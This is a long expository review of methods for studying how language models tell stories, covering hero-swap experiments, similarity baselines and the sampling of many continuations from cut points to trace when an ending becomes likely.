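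Automatic judges can also fill in a questionnaire about each story. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to answer 304 questions about each of 61,608 stories, written by people or by one of five models. One question was whether the protagonist's choices bring about the resolution. In a check of 240 answers, Gemini's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

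Sedaghat Payam (2026) later checked the same data in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reviewing the answers to 14 of the questions for 400 of the models' stories. In a sample of 200, the new answers matched the old ones 85.5% of the time on whether the narration is in the first or third person, but only 28.5% of the time on how much initiative the protagonist takes. The average distance between stories from the same prompt was 0.138 with the original answers and 0.320 with the reviewed ones. A single person did the review, starting from labels that an AI had suggested, so the reviewed answers aren't necessarily right. Still, the measure depends too much on who answers the questions to support exact figures.

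Models may have more trouble with less familiar categories. Ma and colleagues asked ten models to identify Propp-style functions in two human-written passages, and the best accuracy was 36%. The test was tiny, but the result is enough reason to have people check a sample of the labels before relying on them. Researchers should draw that sample from the same kind of stories they are studying and report agreement separately for easy and hard cases.

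### Similar compared with what?

Many studies measure similarity with embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models' answers were converging. Answers to different prompts had a similarity of only about 0.11, so 0.8 looked very high.

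Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using the same models' answers, they compared pairs that responded to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

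Story prompts cause the same difficulty. Using the original *StoryScope* answers, Sedaghat Payam found that stories by different models were 41% closer when they came from the same prompt than when they came from similar prompts. The gap shrank to 25% in a smaller set where the compared prompts were nearly alike. Much of the resemblance between two models' stories may come from the prompt, which is one more reason to include few details in it.

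A human baseline can also mislead, even when the stories seem to match. For *StoryScope*, a language model wrote each prompt from a finished human story. The models had to follow a summary that the human author never saw, which could explain some of the greater variety of the human stories. D K and Hatzel avoided this problem by using stories that people had written in response to the prompts.

The measured gap between model and human writing also depends on who wrote the human stories. Li and colleagues measured the share of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity. In continuations by the fully trained OLMo model, this share was about 21 percentage points lower than in the original stories from *The New Yorker*, but only 6 or 7 points lower than in stories from a public website and a set of writing workshops. Using only the website stories would have made the model's writing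 seem close to human writing.

A human collection also has many authors, while a model is in some sense one author, and one person's stories might look alike too. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model with itself at different stages of training, so differences between human authors can't explain their result. They sampled five continuations of each opening at every stage. The variation among the five fell to 0.83 of the base model's level after instruction tuning and to about 0.4 after the later stages.

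New human baselines are becoming hard to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the prompts. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

### Different words, same story

A remedy can make stories look more varied without changing what happens in them. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five rewordings meant to encourage originality. The most effective rewording told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of variety, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied, from 44 to 120. Longer texts can inflate such a measure because they have more room to differ, but the answers to this prompt were the shortest of all.

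A language model sorted the answers by their core idea. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. Among the answers that the model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The poets' metaphors were partly new, but most of the measured variety was in the wording.

The same can happen with stories: one about Hemlock may have the same plot as one about Elara. Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not claim that their method diversifies plots. When they removed the five required elements from the prompt, the stories became more alike regardless of how the characters got their names. To find out whether a model has stopped telling its default story, an investigator therefore has to compare plots as well as names.

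## Changing one element of a story and recording what else changes

Counting and comparing sampled stories can show what a model repeats, but not which parts of a story depend on others, such as whether changing the hero also changes the villain. Benzon began studying this in January 2023, nine months before he collected the twenty stories, by having ChatGPT retell a story with a different hero.

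### From myths to Princess Aurora

The idea came from the three hero stories Benzon had compared. In one, a man kills a dragon with a sword. In another, Princess Aurora calms a dragon by singing to it. In the third, the mayor sends a stray dog to the pound, and a kind-hearted boy called Timmy builds it a secret shelter. In *The structuralist aesthetics of ChatGPT*, Benzon observed that each hero's methods fit the hero's character. If Timmy had drawn a sword and killed the mayor, the story would no longer be coherent.

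Lévi-Strauss had looked for this kind of fit in the myths he compared. Benzon thought Lévi-Strauss was sure that some constraint governed the parts of a myth but had no direct way to show it. Benzon could choose what to change, so his own comparisons were experiments, though he changed only the prompt.

He started with the Aurora story, which ChatGPT had written when he asked for a story about a hero. In one experiment he asked ChatGPT to retell it with Prince William the Lazy in place of Aurora, keeping the basic story but making other changes "if you think they are necessary". In another he asked for "a similar story about XP-708-DQ". He expected ChatGPT to read this as a robot's name, like R2-D2 in *Star Wars*.

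Benzon divided such stories into five segments, which he named Donné (French for "given", meaning the opening situation), Disturb, Plan, Enact and Celebrate. The two swaps turned out like this:

| Segment | Aurora (source) | William the Lazy | XP-708-DQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donné | A gentle princess with a beautiful singing voice | A kind prince with a quick wit and a reputation for laziness | A clever robot with a silver body and glowing red eyes |
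| Disturb | A dragon terrorises the kingdom, and no knight can defeat it | The same, word for word | A witch casts a spell on the kingdom, and no knight can stop her |
| Plan | She travels for days through the snow to the dragon's lair | He stays in his castle and makes a potion that protects knights from fire | It travels through mountains and forests to the witch's lair |
| Enact | She sings until the dragon is calm | The knights defeat the dragon while he advises them from the castle | It defeats the witch in battle |
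| Celebrate | The people cheer, and she lives happily ever after | The same, with a moral about the advantages of laziness | The same |

The prompt for William's story specified a name, a title and the word "Lazy". ChatGPT added the jokes, the potion, the fighting knights and the moral. Benzon assumed that the potion was there so that William could save the kingdom while staying lazy. The knights had to do the fighting, but they couldn't beat the dragon earlier in the story, so they needed help.

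The prompt specified only the hero's name, XP-708-DQ. ChatGPT made the hero a robot, as Benzon had expected, but also replaced the dragon with a witch and the song with a battle. Benzon left readers to explain the witch.

Several days later, he used the same prompt at the start of a new session. This time the robot lived in "a galaxy far, far away", and when aliens threatened the peace, it talked to them until they agreed to a treaty. The differences between the two robot stories must therefore have a cause other than the prompt, such as chance, earlier text in the first session or an update to ChatGPT. The second robot is as peaceful as Aurora, but someone who had seen only the first robot story might have concluded that changing a princess into a robot makes the hero violent.

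### The conjecture of nested distributions

Benzon's working paper, *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, contains twelve such experiments. He found that the story changed more when the new character differed more from the old one. When he replaced Aurora with Prince Henry the Eloquent, the prince talked to the dragon instead of singing, and much of the text stayed the same. When he turned Aurora into a giant chocolate milkshake, the dragon became a heatwave, and ice cream and cakes replaced the knights and soldiers.

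His conjectured hierarchy of probabilities was meant to explain this. In it, the course of the whole story limits what can happen in each segment, and the segment limits what each sentence can say. Benzon does not give a formula, but one way to write the idea is

*P*(*t*, *s*, *w*) = *P*(*t*) × ∏ₖ *P*(*s*ₖ | *t*, *s*₁ … *s*ₖ₋₁) × ∏ₖ∏ⱼ *P*(*w*ₖⱼ | *s*ₖ, earlier sentences)

where *t* is the course of the story, *s*ₖ is the content of segment *k*, and *w*ₖⱼ is the *j*th sentence in that segment. A new hero changes *t*, so the effects can appear in any segment. A change that matters only to one sentence, such as the colour of the dragon, should have little effect elsewhere. The twelve experiments all changed a main character, so they don't test whether small changes stay local.

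The argument from the stories to the hierarchy has five steps:

1. The new story differs from the source in more ways than the prompt specified.
2. The swap caused the extra differences.
3. The extra differences fit the new hero, while the order of the segments stays the same.
4. Something in the model therefore connects the hero to later events.
5. That connection is a hierarchy of distributions for the story, its segments and its sentences.

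Anyone can confirm from the texts that ChatGPT changed more than Benzon specified. It is harder to show that the swap caused the additional changes, because a model may alter a story when retelling it even without a swap.

Benzon also judged for himself whether the changes fitted the hero, and he knew which hero he had asked for, which makes it easy to find a reason for a detail after the fact. For example, Aurora the Terrible's "piercing green eyes" seem right for a frightening princess, but Henry the Eloquent and Cruella De Vil have them too, so this is probably a stock phrase.

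If swapping the hero reliably changes later events, something in the computation must connect those events to the hero. That connection doesn't require a three-level hierarchy. Benzon says he chose the names of the five segments himself, and in these stories the segments largely follow the paragraph breaks.

### Other explanations for the changes

ChatGPT may have changed so much because Benzon said it could. In *Pattern, Conceptual Ontology, and the Well-Turned Story [ChatGPT]* (2024), he asks why ChatGPT did not change only the protagonist, "as I explicitly requested", but he also says that he had allowed any other changes. He didn't give that permission in the first robot prompt, but he asked for "a similar story" there and for "the same story" in the William prompt. This wording may partly explain why the dragon survived in William's story and not in the robot's. But permission alone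 can't explain why the changes suit the hero.

The model may have copied the parts that stayed the same, since the source story was in the prompt and transformers can easily repeat earlier text with substitutions. Benzon suggested that "induction heads" might do this. Researchers at Anthropic had described these as parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that came after it will come next.

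The stories in Benzon's 2024 experiment look very much like copies of the source story with substitutions. In the source, a village girl named Elara restores a magic orb. Benzon replaced her with Z78-ß∆-9.06Q, which turned the village into a futuristic city, and then with a candied kumquat, which turned it into a kingdom of sweets. The events stayed in the same order, so he saw one story structure in three worlds and wondered whether the model stored the structure's slots in one place and their fillers in others. But each version has nine paragraphs (Benzon counts seven), and the third paragraph always begins "In that moment" and the eighth "In a dazzling display". Z78 even finds a hologram of "the same enchanted forest from the previous tale". The constant order is therefore weak evidence that the model has a story structure of its own.

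A story can also contain text that was not in its source. Benzon derived Aurora the Swift from the story of William, who never leaves his castle. Yet she "traveled for days, braving the cold and the snow", exactly as the first Aurora had. ChatGPT could have copied the sentence from the first story if that story was still in the session. Otherwise, it probably tends to use that sentence when it writes about princesses and dragons. Either way, the new nickname doesn't explain the wording.

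Ordinary associations between words may account for many of the new details. Names like XP-708-DQ usually belong to robots, and lazy people leave the work to others. One word can have a large effect even when the model has no source story to copy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which the model Gemma wrote a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". The introduction was about the actor's secret gifts to charity. When the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity plot disappeared.

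Such associations could also shape a story one word at a time. The first robot story begins in "a land far, far away" and the second in "a galaxy far, far away". Once the model has written "galaxy", aliens and asteroid fields become more likely than witches and forests. The details would then fit together even if nothing had determined the plot in advance.

A name also has many associations. *CineSubBench* (2026) changed the names of the main characters in film subtitles and had five models write narratives from them. The average score fell for every model, most for GPT-5.6 Sol (by 0.48) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (by 0.35), though the drops for the other three could have been chance. The paper notes that a new name can differ from the original in the gender and culture it suggests, in how familiar it is and in how the model splits it into tokens, so the test can't show which of these mattered.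 Benzon's swap has the same problem, because William differs from Aurora in name, sex and title as well as in being lazy.

### Controls for a swap experiment

The most important control is to have the model retell the story without any swap. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a plain retelling can change. The researchers had ChatGPT retell 116 short stories written by people, then retell each result twice more, using different accounts so that it could not see the other versions. The first retelling was much shorter than the original, while the next two changed little. (When people did the same task, 55 to 60% of the concepts were new at every step.) If the researchers had also swapped the hero in the first retelling, they might have mistaken the shortening for an effect of the swap. Aurora's story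 came from ChatGPT, so a plain retelling may change it less, but an investigator would have to measure this.

A second control swaps in a name that should make no difference. Even when Benzon replaced Aurora with a Prince Harry who had no nickname, the story changed, and Harry fought the dragon with a sword. Another princess, such as Princess Clara, would be a better choice. Testing "Princess Aurora the Lazy" as well would separate the effect of laziness from the effects of the prince's name and sex.

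To test for copying, the investigator can ask for a hero story about William the Lazy without supplying a source. ChatGPT produced the five segments in order without a source when it wrote the Aurora story, but we can't tell from one story how often it does so. To test the effect of the permission, the investigator can tell the model to change nothing else. Each condition needs many stories, all from separate sessions, and the people who sort them should not know which prompt produced which story.

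The following counts are invented, to show how such an experiment might turn out with 50 stories per condition:

| Condition | Someone else defeats the enemy | The enemy is not a dragon | All five segments in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retelling with no swap | 2 | 3 | 49 |
| Princess Clara | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| William the Lazy | 38 | 5 | 47 |
| William the Lazy, "change nothing else" | 21 | 1 | 50 |
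| William the Lazy, no source story | 31 | 33 | 24 |

For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* stories, the difference has an approximate 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

Someone else defeats the enemy in 76% of the William stories and 6% of the Clara stories, a difference of 70 percentage points, give or take 14. The swap clearly affects who does the fighting. It has no visible effect on whether the dragon disappears, which happens in five William stories and four Clara stories. Without permission to make other changes, the model has someone else defeat the enemy in 42% of the William stories, a drop of 34 points, give or take 18. So the permission accounts for part of the effect, but William, the lazy prince, still leaves the fighting to others far more often than Clara does.

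In the last column, the segments are in order in at least 47 of 50 stories whenever the model has a source, but in only 24 of 50 without one. From these numbers, we would conclude that the order stayed the same largely because the model copied the source, whereas the link between laziness and delegation did not depend on the source. Benzon's experiments can't show which patterns come from copying, because he always supplied a source story and seldom repeated a swap.

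### An earlier dispute about story grammars

Psychologists and computer scientists had already argued about a similar inference, from the structure of stories to the minds of people who remember them. In 1975, David Rumelhart proposed a grammar for stories, a set of rules that divide a story into parts as ordinary grammar divides a sentence. For example, a story consists of a setting and an episode, and an episode consists of an event and a reaction. In 1977, Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson published their own grammar and a study of how people remember stories. In studies of this kind, people recalled some parts of a story better than others and tended to put out-of-order events back into the usual order. Supporters took these results as evidence for story grammars.

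Black and Wilensky (1979), in *An evaluation of story grammars*, objected to story grammars on formal and semantic grounds and argued for an approach based on what stories are about. *A Re‐Evaluation of Story Grammars* (1981) replied that Black and Wilensky had misapplied the theory of formal languages and relied on doubtful analogies with English grammar. The dispute continued until at least 1983, when Wilensky offered his own theory in *Story grammars versus story points*.

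The most useful evidence for our purposes comes from an experiment that used no stories. *Plan Understanding, Narrative Comprehension, and Story Schemas* (Brewer, 1982) describes how Lichtenstein and Brewer showed people videotapes of someone doing an everyday task, such as setting up a slide projector, and then tested their memory of it. Viewers recalled actions that served a goal better than other actions, and main steps better than minor ones. If an action was out of its usual place, they tended to move it back when recalling it. Essentially the same results had seemed to support story grammars. Brewer concluded that the results came mostly from people's knowledge of how plans work, which people also use to understand characters in stories.

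The same could be true of ChatGPT. Repair manuals and fairy tales both present trouble, a plan, an action and a result in that order. A useful control would be to give the model an account of a plumber fixing a leak and ask for the same account with a lazy plumber or XP-708-DQ. If the changes spread as they do in stories, there would be little reason to explain them by anything specific to stories.

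Benzon used the term "story grammar" in January 2023 but gave it up at the beginning of February because nobody had given ChatGPT rules for stories. In older story-writing programs, people had written the rules and put them into the software "from above", but he could see nothing in ChatGPT apart from the neural network. He preferred "story trajectory", meaning a path through the space of the network's possible internal states, with the five segments as regions along the way. The new term avoids suggesting explicit rules, but it describes internal states, so it is no easier to confirm from the stories than a grammar.

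### One word changed for 236 countries

Chatbot users often edit their story prompts. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 24,291 sets of edited story prompts from public ChatGPT logs. For a sample of 500 edits, they measured separately how much the prompt and the story changed, in wording and in meaning, by subtracting a similarity score from one. In a swap experiment, such scores could show when a small change to the prompt has a large effect on the story, if the investigator also measures how much two stories from the same prompt differ. In a smaller analysis that the researchers regard as only suggestive, adding or removing dialogue or setting was most often associated with a change in the story's overall shape. Changing or removing a character's culture was among the edits least associated with such a change.

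A much larger experiment on nationality points to the same conclusion. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) sent OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", filling in "Norwegian", "Angolan" and so on. They collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries (11,800 in all) and another 50 from a prompt with no nationality. The model had no source story to copy, and the 50 repetitions per country show how much stories from the same prompt vary.

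Changing the nationality changed the details. "Whispering" appears in the titles of 33 of the 50 Norwegian stories, whereas no American title contains "whisper", "secret" or "echo". Twenty-three of the American titles begin with "The Last Train". Norwegian heroines meet forest spirits, but the American stories contain nothing supernatural. Olive trees are common in both Israeli and Palestinian stories, though the conflict is much more visible in the Palestinian ones. In one Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men. The opponents in Israeli stories are vaguer, such as masked individuals or a property developer.

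The plot changed far less. In most of the stories that Rettberg and Wigers describe, someone lives in or returns to a small community, finds that it is losing touch with its traditions, and revives it by organising a festival or another shared project. They point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales are almost the opposite. The hero, Askeladden, leaves home, defeats his opponents by cunning, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

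The evidence is stronger for the details than for the plot. A computer counted the words in all 11,800 stories, but no one read all 20 million words. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Israeli and Palestinian stories closely and sampled those from many other countries, finding little new after the first ten from each. This is good evidence of a common plot, but it doesn't measure what share of the stories follow it. Rettberg's earlier grant proposal for the project, *AI STORIES* (2023), suggested using coders unfamiliar with the project, which would make such a count more convincing.

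The prompt itself may have encouraged the plot. Naming a nationality, as in "Norwegian story", could suggest heritage and tradition. The 50 stories generated without a nationality in the prompt can help to test this, although Rettberg and Wigers generated them more than a month after the others. The word "potential" in the prompt could also matter. They included it because without it the model had often summarised existing novels. When they later left it out, the stories were usually in each country's own language. They also say that the prompt might be the cause of the similarity.

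Benzon might see these stories as one trajectory with different fillers. Rettberg and Wigers, however, write that language models "do not explicitly model narrative structures" and simply predict strings of text. The recurring plot is not enough evidence to choose between these views, and Rettberg and Wigers leave open whether it is a clue to how models infer narrative structure from their training data.

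## Cutting a story short and sampling many continuations

Comparing finished stories can show that a lazy prince tends to leave the fighting to others, but not when in the story this became likely. To find that point, an investigator can cut a story off partway, have the model continue it many times from there, and count how often each ending occurs.

### From cut points to a curve

The procedure has four steps:

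1. Choose the cut points, such as the end of every sentence.
2. At each one, give the model the story so far and sample *K* continuations.
3. Sort the continuations by outcome, using a rule written beforehand.
4. Plot the share of each outcome against the position of the cut.

Take a story in which Elias's lamp fails near the end. With 100 continuations from each cut, the counts might look like this (the numbers are invented):

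| Last event before the cut | Continuations in which the lamp fails |
|---|---|
| Elias wakes up | 40 |
| He climbs the stairs | 43 |
| He sees that the oil is low | 81 |
| A storm begins | 88 |
| The lamp flickers | 99 |

The rise from 43 to 81 is 38 percentage points, give or take 12, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The steps from 40 to 43 and from 81 to 88 could easily be noise. For this model, the sentence about the oil therefore raised the likelihood of the ending the most, and cutting the story at different points within that sentence could narrow the effect down to a word.

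The curve was bound to rise somewhere, because the investigator picked a story in which the lamp fails. If *E* is the ending and the *w*ᵢ are all the ways the next sentence could go, then

*P*(*E* | text) = Σᵢ *P*(*w*ᵢ | text) × *P*(*E* | text + *w*ᵢ)

The current probability of the ending is the weighted average of its probabilities after each possible next sentence. If one sentence raises it, others the model could have written must lower it. For example, if the model mentions the low oil half the time and the lamp fails in 81% of those continuations, it must fail in only about 5% of the others for the average to be 43%. A rising curve is therefore no evidence that the model was steering towards the ending, but where the curve rises and how suddenly are informative.

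The number of continuations needed depends on the question. Li and colleagues cut each story at 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its length and sampled five continuations per cut. Five is plenty for averages over their 3,500 stories but too few for tracing a single story, because an outcome with a true probability of 50% appears in all five continuations or in none of them about 6% of the time.

The model should also have the same text in its context as when it wrote the story. Any added instruction can change the probabilities. Li and colleagues, for example, instructed their chat checkpoints to continue in the same style and finish in about a given number of words. If a chat model wrote the story, the best match is to repeat the original prompt and put the story's opening in the model's own turn, though not every API allows this.

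Finally, to estimate the model's own probabilities, an investigator needs to sample with a temperature of 1 and a top-*p* of 1. Many set-ups use top-*p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to *p*, so setting *p* to 1 discards nothing.

### Echoes of a plot

In Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) cut the story just before this answer and had GPT-4 continue it 100 times. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman says to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Someone who read only one continuation would probably think the second left was an arbitrary detail.

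To measure such repetition, the researchers divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words and cut it after each one. They then estimate how often the plot of segment *i* recurs in continuations from an earlier cut *j*. This is the echo probability,

*p*ᵢⱼ = (1/*K*) Σₖ *a*(*s*ᵢ, *C*ⱼₖ)

where *s*ᵢ is the segment and *C*ⱼₖ is the *k*th continuation from cut *j*. The function *a* is 1 if the continuation contains a similar piece of plot anywhere, ignoring names and specific objects, and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-4 makes this judgment. On 20 test pairs its answers correlated strongly with people's (0.85).

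The Sui Generis score of a segment combines the echo probabilities from all the cuts before it:

SGᵢ = −Σⱼ λʲ ln *p*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ λʲ, for *j* = 1 to *i* − 1

The logarithm makes rare plot elements score high. The constant λ is less than 1, so early cuts count for more. An event that the model would write given only the first sentence is more of a cliché than one it writes only when given most of the story.

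Suppose three cuts come before a segment and λ is 0.5, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the echo probabilities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is

(0.5 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.125 × 0.11) / 0.875 ≈ 0.51

If they are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, it is

(0.5 × 4.61 + 0.25 × 4.61 + 0.125 × 0.69) / 0.875 ≈ 4.05

The model could have produced the first segment from the start, but the second became likely only just before it appeared. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which would give 0.41 and 3.44.

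They scored stories from Reddit, plot summaries of television episodes, and stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same beginnings. The human plots scored much higher than the models' stories, beating LLaMA-3's by more than six points on average. When GPT-4 supplied the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, so the two models evidently shared many plot elements. Both models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

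The score also matches readers' surprise to some extent. Four people rated 159 segments from nine of LLaMA-3's stories for how surprising they were, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the scores. A single rater's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.38 and 0.49. But the raters saw no human-written stories, so their ratings can't show whether readers would notice the gap between human and model stories.

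There is also reason to doubt the size of that gap between human and model scores, because much of it may come from how the program scores plot elements that never recur. With *K* = 20, an element that recurs once has an echo probability of 0.05, which contributes 3.00 to the average. If it never recurs, its probability is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The program apparently substitutes one in a million, since the highest score in the published examples is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001). Yet an element absent from all 20 continuations could have a true rate as high as 14%, which would contribute only about 2.

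One of the researchers' own tests also supports this. They had GPT-4 build a story piece by piece, keeping the highest-scoring of 100 candidates each time. With 20 continuations per cut, the story scored as high as human writing. With 100 continuations, it scored 3.8, 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt, because the larger sample included echoes missing from the smaller one.

The scoring continuations also used a top-*p* of 0.5, while the models wrote their stories with a top-*p* of 1. Unusual developments were therefore less likely to appear in the continuations than in the model's ordinary output. Because a model writes the continuations for every story, a high score for a human plot means that the model rarely writes it, though other people might write it often.

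### Resampling at every token

Fifty-word segments are too long to show whether an ending depends on a single word. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such words, which they call forking tokens. "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" lead to different stories. The researchers wondered whether the choice between "in a" and "in the" might also change the story.

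Their method starts from one finished text. At each position, it takes up to ten possible tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. It inserts each in turn, samples 30 continuations, and weights the results by the token's probability, as in the formula for *P*(*E* | text) above. A statistical model then detects any sudden changes in the outcome probabilities along the text. The investigator needs the token probabilities, which some APIs supply, but not the model's weights. Analyzing each text took about a million tokens, or $2 with GPT-3.5, the now outdated model they tested.

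For stories, the prompt supplied the first sentence and two possible last sentences, and GPT-3.5 had to write a five-sentence story that ended with one of them. Sudden changes appeared in only 7% of these 30 stories (95% interval 2% to 21%), compared with 43% of answers to a set of exam questions and 63% in a puzzle about joining letters. More often, the probabilities shifted gradually from one ending to the other. But GPT-3.5 could read both endings in the prompt, so the result may not apply to endings that a model has to invent.

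Single words could still matter a great deal in these stories. The researchers also estimated the chance of getting through a whole text without drawing any token that would greatly change the outcome probabilities, which averaged 27% for stories. With only two possible endings, their threshold for a great change is a shift of about 42 percentage points. Sudden changes were therefore rare in the text the model actually wrote, but there were enough alternative tokens along the way that a fresh run would probably draw one that caused such a change.

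Some apparent forks are noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations at every token, and the jagged curves became smooth except at a few real forks. The noise fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent samples, so halving it takes four times as many continuations. Cutting the story less often saves money but can miss a fork. With 30 continuations per cut, the average error near forks was 0.067 when the cuts were four tokens apart, 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at sixteen. The error hardly grew at wider spacings because the method had already missed the fork.

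These tests used multiple-choice questions and two small models, so the best spacing for stories is unknown. If stories do tend to drift, cutting at the end of each sentence should lose little, and the investigator can resample token by token only within sentences where the curve jumps.

### How soon an ending becomes predictable

A model can also continue stories it did not write. In *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B proposed 100 endings after each sentence of a story, starting 10% of the way in, and a smaller model judged which ones matched what actually happened. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", the ending became harder to predict about 60% of the way through, when a husband walks a woman home alone. At 91% of the way through, 45 of the 100 endings were still wrong.

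Over the last fifth of each story, an average of 60.7% of the proposed endings were wrong for fiction from *The New Yorker*, compared with 21.5% for stories by ten leading language models. The figures for two collections of amateur stories were 31.1% and 37.5%, so a large part of the gap is probably between professional writers and everyone else. Some of the judge's decisions were also debatable. It agreed with the majority of three human readers on 68.3% of endings, though two readers agreed with each other only slightly more often (70.5%).

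These curves show how well Qwen can guess an ending, which may differ from how likely the ending was for the model that wrote the story. Qwen also had to skip straight to the end. If the author model had continued sentence by sentence, it might have reached a different ending.

When a story could go in many directions, a plot with one curve per outcome becomes hard to read. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) describes a way to summarize the outcomes at each point as a single number, their entropy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 continuations at each point of stories told by people, and a program classified the next event in each. The entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p* over the possible events, is zero if all 50 continuations agree and highest if they are spread evenly across the events. It measures how open the story is at that point, but not which events are likely.

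Estimating a writer's own probabilities for how a story will continue requires continuations from that writer. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) defines an ideal reader of detective stories who knows these probabilities but not which ending the writer will choose. In one story by Gemini 2.5 Flash, even this reader had no advantage over a naive one until the story revealed the culprit's name. A human author could have had a culprit in mind all along and given no clues. Whether a language model could do the same depends on where it could store such a choice.

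### What the model carries forward

A standard transformer computes its hidden states only from its fixed weights and the text so far, so chance enters only when the software draws a token, which then becomes part of the text. Companies store some of the model's earlier calculations to save time, but *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) points out that the same tokens always produce the same stored values. These values therefore contain no choice that the model made without writing it down.

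If the lamp fails in 43 of 100 continuations and survives in the other 57, the hidden states that all 100 started from can't have held a decision that it would fail. Since nothing else carries over from the earlier writing, the continuations are fair draws from everything the model might do next. With enough of them, an investigator can estimate the model's distribution over endings from that point as precisely as they like.

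*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains this with the game of twenty questions. ChatGPT agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no to the player's questions. When the player gives up, ChatGPT names an object that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates that last reply, ChatGPT may name a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start and kept it.

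*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a similar test. After four turns of Hangman, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. Four models passed in 2 to 12% of games when they could see only the public conversation, and in 82 to 98% when the researchers also kept the models' hidden reasoning text, where a model can write its word down.

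The researchers also prove that a model limited to the conversation can't reliably keep a secret word. Suppose "crane" and "crate" both fit the game so far and the player guesses N. A host with a fixed word must say yes if the word is "crane" and no if it is "crate". The model reads the same text in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same.

The twenty-questions example also assumes that each new answer fits the earlier ones, which doesn't always happen. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode in which it had to choose a five-digit number and score their guesses. In every game it said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh guess. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, and it then told the player that 73685 was wrong.

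Wagner and colleagues use Charles Dickens's *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* to explain the difference between a writer's plan and a distribution over endings. Dickens died before finishing the novel, and several other writers supplied endings. He may have had a particular ending in mind that a reader could not work out from the finished chapters. A language model that stops at the same page has no such ending, unless it has already written one in text that the reader can't see.

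The argument shows only that no ending is fixed beyond what the text fixes. The model could still have a plan, because its hidden states could represent a likely ending, or several possible ones, long before the story reaches it. After ten answers in twenty questions, the hidden states might represent "horse" and "cow" as the leading candidates, or they might represent only the ten answers, with the model working out a suitable object when the player asks for one. Regenerating the reply could produce horses and cows in the same proportions either way. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the model represents the candidates.

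An ending that is nearly certain from the start doesn't show when the model chose it, either. When GPT-3.5 solved simple puzzles about flipping a coin, almost all the continuations sampled from each point, starting with the first token, reached the same answer. Bigelow and colleagues wrote that the model "decides" at the beginning. But the answer follows from the question, so a model that worked it out only in its last sentence would produce the same pattern. Similarly, a happy ending could be 95% likely from the first word of a story because the model nearly always writes one when it gets to the end.

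A story can also fork suddenly at a word even if the model represented where the story was going before that word. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who said "hole" instead of "hotel" by mistake would be unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might. They take this as a sign that people plan what they say to some degree and models decide as they go. But a model could represent a story about a hotel before writing the word and still change the story if the software happened to draw "hole", because it would then compute new hidden states from text containing "hole".

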